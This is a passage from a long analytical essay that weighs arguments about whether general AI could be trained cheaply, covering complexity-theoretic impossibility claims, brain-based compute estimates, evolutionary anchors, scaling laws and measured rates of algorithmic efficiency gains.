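In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues offered a proof directly about general AI. They imagined an engineer who can use any learning method and collect examples of how people behave in different situations. Her goal is a program of limited size that chooses a human-like response noticeably more often than chance. Van Rooij's team argued that a method that could find such a program efficiently could also efficiently solve problems as hard as 3-SAT, which most computer scientists think is impossible. They concluded that building human-like AI by learning from data is "intrinsically computationally intractable", meaning that the computation needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer can handle large cases.

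Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the distribution of the data, meaning how often each combination of situation and response occurs. The proof requires a method that works for every distribution a computer could efficiently sample, including ones designed to be as hard to learn as possible, but an engineer needs a method for only one distribution, that of actual human behavior. If human behavior has regularities that make it easier to learn than the hardest cases, the theorem doesn't apply to it.

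Ordinary cases of a problem can be far easier than the hardest ones. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is intractable in the worst case, if the usual assumptions are right. *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that people have nevertheless found the shortest route for up to 85,900 cities, and a route through 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05 percent of the shortest. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a 2023 forum post, adds that people can often avoid a hard problem altogether. Engineers design modern processors, for example, without the impossible amount of trial and error that someone who had never seen one might expect.

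According to Guerzhoy, anyone trying to repair the proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and then show that human behavior, so defined, is among the hard cases. They would also have to account for the assumptions built into a particular learning system, since the right ones could make the task much easier. Limiting the claim to some part of the data doesn't avoid these problems, because they would have to define that part.

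The proof also doesn't easily account for children, who learn to behave like people partly from examples. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, notes that the limits expected from complexity theory might apply to brains just as much as to computers. Children don't start from nothing, as a defender of van Rooij's argument can point out, because evolution has already shaped their brains. But a machine could also start with useful structure built in, and the theorem doesn't establish how hard that structure would be to find.

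If the proof worked, it would apply to the largest AI companies as well as to hobbyists. When a problem is intractable, a computer a million times as powerful can solve only slightly larger cases. Someone who believes that scaling up current methods will produce general AI therefore can't use this argument against cheap routes.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026), Landgrebe and Smith restate their case that general AI is impossible. They argue that computers can only run mathematical models, and that human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings. They think nobody can build an adequate model of such a system, and conclude that no computer, however fast, can reproduce its behavior.

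They support this with the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if watching one example of it for long enough gives the same average as watching many examples at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average across many players grows by 5 percent a round, but a typical player loses about 5 percent a round. If everyone starts with $100, the typical player has about 52 cents after 100 rounds, while the average is about $13,000 because a few lucky players hold nearly all the money.

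Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic too, so past data don't represent the future. The usual guarantees for machine learning assume that a system will face the same distribution of cases in use as in training. If that assumption fails, they say, good results in training guarantee nothing about later performance.

One reply is that a brain is a physical system, so a computer could in principle simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith agree that intelligence is physical, but argue that a simulation would need the equations and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. They add that even a perfect copy of one brain would not predict an open environment.

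This is a reasonable answer to people who propose copying a brain particle by particle, but a much weaker one to people who want to build a different machine that does the same work. Turbulent air is also very hard to model, yet engineers built airplanes without predicting every gust. They used controls that could correct for gusts as they came, and autopilots now make these corrections without a human. Similarly, a machine might cope with a changing world by detecting and correcting its mistakes, without having a complete model of that world.

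The lack of a guarantee also doesn't prove impossibility, because a system can do well in new conditions without a theorem showing that it will. A computer can easily handle Peters's gamble. A program that stakes only a quarter of its wealth in each round has a typical gain of about 0.6 percent instead of a typical loss of 5 percent. Landgrebe and Smith warn that this simple example doesn't generalize to real complex systems, which is fair, but then they need an argument that separates the non-ergodic processes a machine can handle from those it can't.

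Their own view of the brain makes this harder. They write that the human brain can respond appropriately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, which they call intelligence. Their argument allows for brains only because they deny that brains work by running mathematical models. But if a physical object can respond this way without a complete model of its surroundings, a complete model isn't necessary. They would have to show that no computer can do whatever the brain does instead, and the difficulty of modeling a brain in detail doesn't show that.

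Landgrebe and Smith spend much of the paper criticizing the tests that companies use to show progress. They cite a widely used programming test that OpenAI stopped reporting in February 2026, after finding serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 problems it audited. But they accept that flawed tests do not prove their thesis. They predict that machines will fail new tests that resemble nothing in their training data. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that had no known solution to memorize, but mathematics has fixed rules, so Landgrebe and Smith could answer that it isn't the kind of open-ended setting they mean.

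### What does physics require?

Physics sets a minimum price for one step of computing. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much energy as heat:

minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

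Nvidia's H100 chip draws up to 700 watts and performs at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is around 250 million times the physical minimum for erasing one bit. But each operation erases many bits inside the chip. If it erases 1,000, which is a rough guess, the chip still uses about 250,000 times the minimum energy.

At Landauer's limit, and with the same guess, the 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 4 would take about 400 kilowatt-hours, or about two weeks of electricity for an American home. The actual run used about 170 million kilowatt-hours, assuming 700 watts per chip and Epoch's estimate of 246 million chip-hours. So physics does not prevent even a very large training run from being cheap, although nobody knows how to build hardware that efficient. The limit might not even apply to some computers, because in 1973 Charles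 Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a computer can in principle do any calculation without erasing information.

The human brain uses far more energy than Landauer's limit requires. A brain that did 10¹⁵ operations a second and erased 1,000 bits in each would need at least 0.003 watts, and a real brain uses about 20 watts. The limit also gives only the minimum energy for each step. To rule out a cheap route to general AI, someone would still have to prove how many steps it takes, which again requires the kind of lower bound that nobody has.

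### Could any of these justify near-certainty?

None of these arguments justifies near-certainty that no cheap route exists. The two arguments that general AI is out of reach have serious gaps, and anyone who accepts either should expect the most expensive projects to fail too. A lower bound on training costs could justify near-certainty that general AI can't be trained cheaply, but nobody is close to proving one.

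A correct bound would also have to be consistent with what people can learn. By the rough estimate used earlier, 20 years of a person's life involve about 6 × 10²³ operations, while a hobbyist's $10,000 buys about 4.5 × 10²¹. If a person can learn the task in 20 years, a bound that excludes the hobbyist has to fall between those two figures, which differ by a factor of only about 130. The bound could be higher only if it also counted the computation needed to find whatever structure evolution built into the newborn brain.

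## Does the human brain show that a cheap route exists?

People can learn almost any kind of intellectual work, and they do it with a brain that runs on about 20 watts, less than many light bulbs. This makes the brain an existence proof, a working example that shows a thing to be possible. The argument from the brain to a cheap route goes like this:

1. Human brains are generally intelligent.
2. A brain needs little power, and it learns what it needs within 20 or 30 years.
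3. The instructions for growing a brain fit in the human genome, which is small.
4. So there is a compact and efficient method of producing general intelligence.
5. A computer could follow that method, or an equally good one, at a similar cost.
6. Therefore, a cheap route to general AI exists.

Few people dispute how much power the brain uses or how long it takes to learn. Most of the disagreement is about whether its efficiency would carry over to computers, and whether anyone could find the method without enormous effort.

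### How much computing does a brain do?

A human brain uses around 5,300 kilowatt-hours of energy in 30 years, while the Grok 4 training run used tens of thousands of times as much. But neurons are very different from chips, and a method that is efficient in one could be inefficient in the other. To work out what the brain's method would cost on a computer, someone has to estimate how many FLOP the same work would take.

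The best-known estimate is in Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which he consulted more than 30 experts. His main method (also explained in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*) counts the signals that pass between neurons. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, connected by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and he puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10 percent.

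Another method estimates the computation done by a part of the brain that engineers can partly imitate, then scales up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, does the equivalent of 10⁹ calculations a second. Scaling that up gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. Neural networks that predict how retinal cells fire need far more computation, and scaling those up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith gives these figures less weight, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

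Carlsmith estimates how much computing power would be enough to match the brain, which may be far more than the minimum. He compares the brain to an old bridge made of 100,000 bricks, which shows that 100,000 bricks are enough to build a bridge, though a better design might need only half as many. His estimate also leaves out memory and data movement, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward low figures.

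### What would a lifetime of learning cost?

Multiplying the brain's speed by the time it takes to grow up gives a rough training cost:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

A billion seconds is almost 32 years. At the rates used earlier for the hobbyist's budget (25 percent utilization and $2 per chip-hour), this much computation costs about $2.2 million. At 40 percent utilization, each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, and the cost falls to $1.4 million. The table uses the 25 percent figure.

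| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | FLOP in a lifetime of learning | Rental cost | Compared with Grok 4's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | $22,000 | 1/50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | $2.2 million | 1/500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | $220 million | 1/5 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | $2.2 trillion | 2,000 times |

So on Carlsmith's middle estimate, a machine that learned as efficiently as a person would be very cheap by the standards of leading AI companies. Even at the bottom of his range, it would be too expensive for a hobbyist with $10,000.

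A person also usually masters only one profession in a lifetime, whereas general AI has to handle nearly all of them. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of work and each takes five more years to learn. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, learning all of them would take about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or a third of the Grok 4 training run. The real figure should be lower, since many professions overlap, and a system that can learn any job on request wouldn't have to learn them all in advance. But if general AI is defined as having every skill from the start, the brain is much weaker evidence for a cheap route.

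Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the lifetime figure in a 2020 draft report that forecast when companies could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She doubted that engineers would match the brain's efficiency, because in other fields the things people build tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts, and more still to manufacture. She therefore multiplied the lifetime figure by about 1,000. After a further adjustment, her median was around 10²⁸ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That is 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4. She gave this method only 5 percent of the weight in her forecast.

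Byrnes argues in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* that this penalty counts the same inefficiency twice. At 25 percent utilization, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second takes about four H100 chips, which draw around 2,800 watts, or 140 times as much as a brain, so the price already includes the inefficiency of human-made hardware. He is right about the hardware, but engineers could also design a learning method worse than the brain's, and converting neurons into FLOP doesn't account for that. Cotra was forecasting what engineers would manage to build, so a penalty for their likely mistakes made sense. But whether a cheap route exists depends on the best method people could follow, however badly their early attempts perform.

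### Byrnes's simple core

Byrnes draws a stronger conclusion from the brain. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which language models lack. He thinks it lies mainly in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he describes as 100 million similar units that start out more or less random and all learn in the same way. He offers several pieces of evidence:

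- The design of the whole brain has to fit in the genome.
- Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees.
- The same brain design, without modification, produced farming, science and rockets, although evolution had not prepared it for any of them.
- Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they created a sign language.

This is good evidence that people have a very general way of learning, and that its design is compact. It is weaker evidence that the method is simple enough for a small team to discover. Byrnes says that nobody knows how the cortex works. Dozens of theories conflict, and the simulations based on them have no practical use. Even if the units look alike, they may depend on many small details of wiring and chemistry.

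Most of his numbers are guesses, and he usually says so. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a general AI from scratch, and he gives his reasons in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). There he takes the low end of Carlsmith's figures, at most 10¹⁴ signals a second and one FLOP for each, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The card he has in mind, Nvidia's RTX 4090, does about 8.3 × 10¹³.

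Byrnes also expects that running the brain's method directly would take much less computation than imitating neurons, perhaps by a factor of 100. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but it would take far longer to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. This comparison is a good reason to expect some reduction, but it doesn't show that the factor would be 100, a figure Byrnes says he states "without justification".

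On this basis, Byrnes was 75 percent confident that one high-end gaming PC from 2023 could run a human-level AI at human speed. The AI would also have to be trained. Raising a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as one year of that engineer's work, so if brain-like AI has the same ratio, anyone who can afford to run it for decades can afford to train it. One estimate puts the ratio for current AI at several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the difference.

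He expects training to take less than a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, so less than about 2 × 10²² FLOP. One RTX 4090, at the speed he gives, would need more than seven years to do that much. He also suggests that one card might finish in "many months", which would require a method several times more efficient. In practice he expects researchers to use at least ten H100s and to finish in a couple of weeks. Renting ten for two weeks costs about $6,700, which a hobbyist could afford.

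Memory could be a bigger obstacle than speed. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of useful information. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. The RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory. Byrnes also reports an objection from Jacob Cannell, who thinks training would take about 1,000 graphics chips because of the memory it needs. Byrnes kept his conclusions but listed memory among his main doubts.

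He guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate the first impressive results of the new method from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. He says that getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but making it much better than any human then takes little more. Although he expects training to be cheap, his estimate doesn't include the work of finding the method, which he thinks is most of the total. He guesses that the method will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

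A commenter on the essay replies that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, but turning it into today's systems still took years of research. The commenter also expects researchers to get an early, inefficient version of any new method working on a large cluster first. On this view, somebody will use a large cluster to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. A cheap route would then exist, but the first general AI would probably be expensive.

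### A small genome can be hard to find

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four chemicals, so it holds two bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. Divided among the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses, that is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per synapse, so the genome can't list the brain's connections. It has to encode general rules for growing a brain, and experience determines much of the rest. This is the best argument that a general learner can have a compact design.

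But 750 megabytes can also hold about 15 million lines of computer code. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, but the part that does could still hold a lot of detail. Some of that detail may consist of good starting assumptions, which every learner needs, as the no-free-lunch theorems show. A foal, for example, can stand soon after birth with little practice. If human learning depends on many assumptions of this kind, the 10²⁴ FLOP figure covers only the last stage of the process, and engineers would have to find those assumptions some other way.

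Byrnes accepts that evolution tuned some parts of the brain's learning method. He thinks a small team could find the necessary settings by trial and error, with help from the 100,000 papers he estimates exist on how the brain works. This is plausible if the cortex uses one learning method with a few dozen important settings, but nobody yet knows how many important settings there are.

Cotra estimated what it cost evolution to produce the brain. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her calculation. She assumed that our average ancestor, over the whole period since the first neurons, had about as much brainpower as a nematode, a tiny worm. That is around 10⁴ FLOP per second. She also assumed that about 10²¹ of these animals were alive at any time, for roughly 10¹⁶ seconds:

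10⁴ × 10²¹ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Evolution's estimated computation is 200 trillion times that of the Grok 4 training run. If finding the method took as much computation as evolution did, no company could come close to finding it.

Engineers have big advantages over evolution, though. Evolution depends on random mutations and favors whatever helps animals survive and reproduce, which is often not intelligence. Engineers can aim at intelligence directly, keep what works and study existing brains. Cotra also considered a more efficient search for a model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes, and her median estimate was about 10³³ FLOP. This is a hundred million times less than her figure for evolution, but still as much computation as two million Grok 4 training runs. She gave this estimate and the evolution estimate 10 percent of the weight each in her forecast.

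Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, argues in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that Cotra's figures should be treated as bounds. Even as an upper bound, 10⁴¹ may be too low, because it covers only the animals' nervous systems, and rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating their surroundings. The computation needed could also be far below 10⁴¹, because a good idea can eliminate most of the computation in a blind search.

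### Does ability come from one insight?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that a single insight could produce general intelligence. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky and in later writing, he argued that a mind's ability comes mostly from a huge stock of content, such as facts, skills and methods for particular tasks. If so, a hobbyist who found an elegant learning rule would still have most of the work ahead.

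Human history supports part of this view. People 10,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, but none of them could have designed an engine, because nobody had yet worked out the mathematics, metalworking and physics it requires. About 100 billion people have ever lived, according to Epoch AI. At up to 10²⁴ FLOP each, their brains have done up to about 10³⁵ FLOP in total. A modern child can learn with little computation partly because earlier people left behind what they had worked out.

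But a computer can use the same inheritance, much of which is already in books and on the internet and doesn't have to be produced again. A person's own stock of content is either in the genome, which is small, or enters the brain during life, when the brain does about 10²⁴ FLOP of computation by Carlsmith's middle estimate. So even if Hanson is right that content matters more than insight, training could still be cheap for a machine that absorbs content as efficiently as a person does.

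His view counts more strongly against a cheap route. If the brain absorbs content by using hundreds of specialized tricks, somebody has to find or copy them all. Evolution works by small changes, each of which usually has to be useful. This suggests that the brain contains many separate improvements, and that researchers who copied some of them would see partial successes. But a partial copy of a finished design may not work, even if the design evolved from simpler ones that did. A modern steam engine developed from simpler working engines, yet someone who copies it piece by piece may find that it does nothing until the last piece is in place.

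### Was evolution lucky?

In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out a problem with the argument that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, clever engineers should be able to as well. Anyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did. Even if it evolves on only one in a billion suitable planets, the people on those planets will see that evolution succeeded.

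This could mean that Cotra's estimate greatly understates how hard the search was. If evolution does 10⁴¹ FLOP on each planet and succeeds on one planet in a billion, it does an average of 10⁵⁰ FLOP per success.

Shulman and Bostrom look to other species for evidence that avoids the problem. Human observers could exist only if our own ancestors became intelligent, but they could exist even if no other species had. Octopuses can solve puzzles, and their last common ancestor with humans was probably a small animal with a simple nervous system that lived more than 500 million years ago. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours more than 300 million years ago, make and use tools. Because these abilities evolved separately, it probably isn't very hard for evolution to get from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal. This evidence doesn't show how much luck it took for the common ancestor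 to evolve, or how hard it is to get from a clever animal to a human.

The timing of evolution is also evidence about how much luck brains required. Suppose intelligent life requires several very unlikely steps, each of which would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, the steps tend to be spread evenly over the available period rather than bunched at the end. Now suppose Earth had five such steps, the last of which produced humans after 4.5 billion years. The chance that at least two of the other four fell within the last 600 million years, when nearly all brain evolution took place, is only about 9 percent. So the evolution of brains probably did not require a long series of lucky accidents, though it may have required one or two.

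How far this objection holds depends on an unresolved dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. One rule is to favor theories on which more observers like oneself exist. This rule removes the objection because it favors theories on which intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that under other rules the objection still partly holds.

The lifetime estimate doesn't depend on how lucky evolution was, because researchers can measure how much energy existing brains use and how long they take to learn.

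### Which denials does the brain rule out?

The brain shows that general intelligence doesn't always need a data center's worth of power. It doesn't prove that a cheap route to general AI exists, because a computer might need far more computation than Carlsmith thinks, or people might be unable to turn the brain's method into software. But if "cheap" means that training costs far less than in the largest current projects, the brain makes it very hard to defend near-certainty that no cheap route exists. Suppose someone gives only a 20 percent chance that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough and, if it is, only a 20 percent chance that people could ever write software that learns as efficiently as a brain. That leaves a 4 percent chance of a route that costs a few million dollars to train, so this person can't be 99 percent sure that none exists.

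It is safer to deny that a $10,000 route exists, because the computation the brain uses to learn would cost more than that even at the low end of Carlsmith's range. Anyone who expects training to be that cheap has to believe, as Byrnes does, that software can do the brain's work with much less computation than those estimates.

The brain is no evidence against the claim that nobody now knows of a cheap route, since nobody can yet specify how the brain learns. It is also only weak evidence against the claim that nobody will find one by a given date. People have had working brains to study for as long as there has been science, and how soon they will understand them well enough to copy the method depends on how much work the discovery takes. We can't infer that from how few resources the brain needs to run and learn.

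## What do the measured costs of AI show?

Nobody has measured how much computation the brain's way of learning would need on a computer, but researchers have measured in detail how much today's AI methods use. With any one method, better results take far more computation. But the computation needed for a given result has fallen quickly as methods have improved, so people cite these measurements both for and against the existence of a cheap route to general AI.

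### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. The usual measure of performance is the loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next in a text.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. With enough text and a well-chosen model size, the loss closely followed this formula:

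loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ ÷ C)^0.05

C is the training compute in petaflop-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each). With one petaflop-day, the loss is 2.66, so the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 7 percent. With a hundred, the loss falls to 2.11 and that probability rises to about 12 percent. Because the exponent is so small, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

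In 2022 a team at DeepMind, led by Jordan Hoffmann, published a version that separates the number of parameters (N) from the number of training tokens (D):

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the loss that would remain with a model of unlimited size and unlimited text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the errors from too small a model and too little text. Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to models they have trained. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so the hobbyist's budget of about 4.5 × 10²¹ FLOP would be enough to train a model with 6 billion parameters on 125 billion tokens.

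A scaling law shows how much compute is enough with a particular method. Its constants come from one family of models, and the formula doesn't apply to methods outside that family, so the law isn't a lower bound on the compute other methods would need.

In the 2020 experiments, Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, the leading design for language models before the transformer. An LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary, while a transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers did, but did worse on later ones. Someone who fitted a scaling law to LSTMs in 2016 could have predicted the cost of a better LSTM very accurately, but would have had no hint that a design with a better curve would appear the following year.

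Design details hardly mattered within the transformer family. A transformer with 6 wide layers had a loss within 3 percent of one with 48 narrower layers. A laboratory that tests hundreds of such variations but never a different family could easily conclude that only scale matters.

The best curve can be hard to find even for one family. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times as much compute to make the model about five times larger and use only twice as much text. Hoffmann's team found that the model and the text should grow by the same factor. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that this correction alone cuts the compute needed for the largest models by a factor of two to four.

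### How fast does the cost of a given ability fall?

Researchers estimate how fast algorithmic efficiency improves by tracking the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Their estimates differ widely.

Ho and Besiroglu's team compared how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text. The compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months (with a margin of error from 5 to 14 months), which means it fell by about two-thirds each year. The team counted only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and not later refinement.

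Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of ability, based on their scores on 38 tests. They assumed that:

ability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b measures the quality of its algorithms and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of Meta's Llama models, chosen because models within a family differ in size but share a training recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of about six each year (e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168)).

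That number depends heavily on k. It is four or five with the first two Llama families and 20 with the third. If extra compute helps less than people thought, better algorithms must explain more of the progress. With statistical error included, the range is 1 (no improvement) to 50.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. For each level of ability, he tracked the model that reached it with the least training compute. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell 16-fold a year by one averaging method and about 60-fold by another.

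The number of years a fall takes is the logarithm of the fall divided by the logarithm of the yearly rate. The table shows the results for a thousandfold fall and for the 110,000-fold fall that would bring Grok 4's training compute within the hobbyist's $10,000.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years for a thousandfold fall | Years from Grok 4 to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 | 10.6 |
| 6-fold | 3.9 | 6.5 |
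| 16-fold | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 | 2.8 |

A company might build the first general AI with an enormous training run. If the compute required then fell at even the slowest of these rates, somebody could train an equally capable system with a thousandth of the compute within seven years. Anyone who expects general AI to come from scale, but is nearly certain that no method using less compute exists, must therefore expect the trend to stop early or not to apply to general AI.

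The cost trends cover abilities that current models have, as measured by tests, and nobody knows how much improvement is left. What counts as cheap can also change without any new method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calculates that the largest training runs of 2030 could use roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today's if growth continues at its recent rate. A $100 million run might then seem cheap, so claims about shortcuts are better stated in dollars or FLOP.

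### Why the estimates differ

Scher measured how cheaply others can match a level of ability that someone has already reached. Followers can train on the outputs of a more capable model, and Scher counts this as progress. Ho and Denain's team excluded models known to have learned this way, because they wanted to relate a model's ability to its own training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly argues that three estimates, all near threefold a year, measure different things and agree partly by coincidence.

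Recent models also do more of their computation after training. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which improves results as much as roughly ten times the pre-training compute would, but each answer then takes more compute. An estimate that counts only training compute overstates how much was saved, because some of the compute has moved from training to running the model.

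Scher's method is also sensitive to individual models. At one level of ability, the compute required fell 30,000-fold a year, while at the next level up it only halved. In the comments on the full version of his post, a critic argued that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and xAI's Grok 3 had inflated the result, because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both models and still got 16-fold by one average and 44-fold by the other. The critic conceded this, but added that newer models may do better partly because developers train them with the tests in mind. Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, and he gives an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

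Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other studies and estimates that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50. It calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". In one of its simpler examples, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, the company's 2020 model, and does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies that efficiency improved two- to fivefold a year. An improvement of several times a year is therefore believable, but the evidence is too weak for forecasts that depend on the exact rate.

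### Do small projects get the same gains?

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether better methods benefit every developer equally, as a yearly rate suggests. They built small models and removed modern improvements one at a time. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the tested improvements made a small transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, whereas multiplying their separate gains predicts 21.7 times. Including published estimates for better data and other changes brought the total to about 76 times. The threefold yearly rate implies a gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023, so most of the gain seemed to be unexplained.

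The team found a likely explanation when they trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size. The transformers' loss fell more steeply with compute, so their advantage grew. Suppose, with invented exponents, that an LSTM's loss falls as C^−0.04 and a transformer's as C^−0.05, where C is the compute each uses. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's at equal loss then grows as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.2, so an advantage of 10 at one scale becomes 100 when the LSTM's compute is 100,000 times larger.

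Gundlach and colleagues extend their measured curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, and estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold from better algorithms. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and the corrected balance between model size and amount of training text for a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The researchers conclude that better algorithms have helped large developers much more than small ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have yielded only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware.

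However, 10¹⁶ FLOP is tiny. At the rates used for the hobbyist's budget, one rented chip can do that much computation in about 40 seconds, for two cents. The hobbyist's $10,000 buys about a third of the compute at which the team estimates the 3,360-fold gain, so a hobbyist today can use most of the improvements made by 2023. The finding matters more for future improvements, because the next big idea might help only above 10²⁶ FLOP, and then nobody with a small budget could benefit from it.

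The large-scale figures are also extrapolations. The biggest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the study extends its results across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that careful tuning might have improved the LSTMs, since few people have studied how to scale them.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reason why gains might favor large projects. Developers expected to have more compute each year, so they may have looked for algorithms that would make good use of it. If so, the pattern reflects what people looked for as much as what is possible. It would be weak evidence of how well a serious search for methods suited to 10²¹ FLOP would do, because few people with large research budgets have had a reason to try one.

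Other evidence is more favorable to small developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the most capable models improved mainly because their training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while efficiency gains shared across the industry contributed only a factor of 7.5. But technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier, and some developers needed 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same ability. Many developers could therefore save a lot of compute by using methods that already exist.

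Better training text may explain much of the progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in model design between GPT-2 and the later OLMo-2 with improvements in publicly available text. The older text collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages popular on Reddit, while newer ones draw on the whole web, with trained filters selecting useful pages. On what they call a naive reading, better data produced most of the progress in pre-training from 2019 to 2024. A small developer can download good text for almost nothing, but someone had to pay for selecting it or for the large model that generated it.

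Forecasts often ignore how improvements in AI vary with scale. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how automation could affect the economy, combines better algorithms and more hardware into one quantity called effective compute. This quantity doesn't account for that variation, which Epoch lists as a limitation. The omission is serious for someone asking what a small budget can achieve.

### Small systems that solve hard puzzles

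Some of the most striking claims for cheap methods involve the ARC-AGI puzzles, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, one before and one after a hidden rule is applied. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorizing old answers doesn't help much. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025, and its puzzles usually combine several rules.

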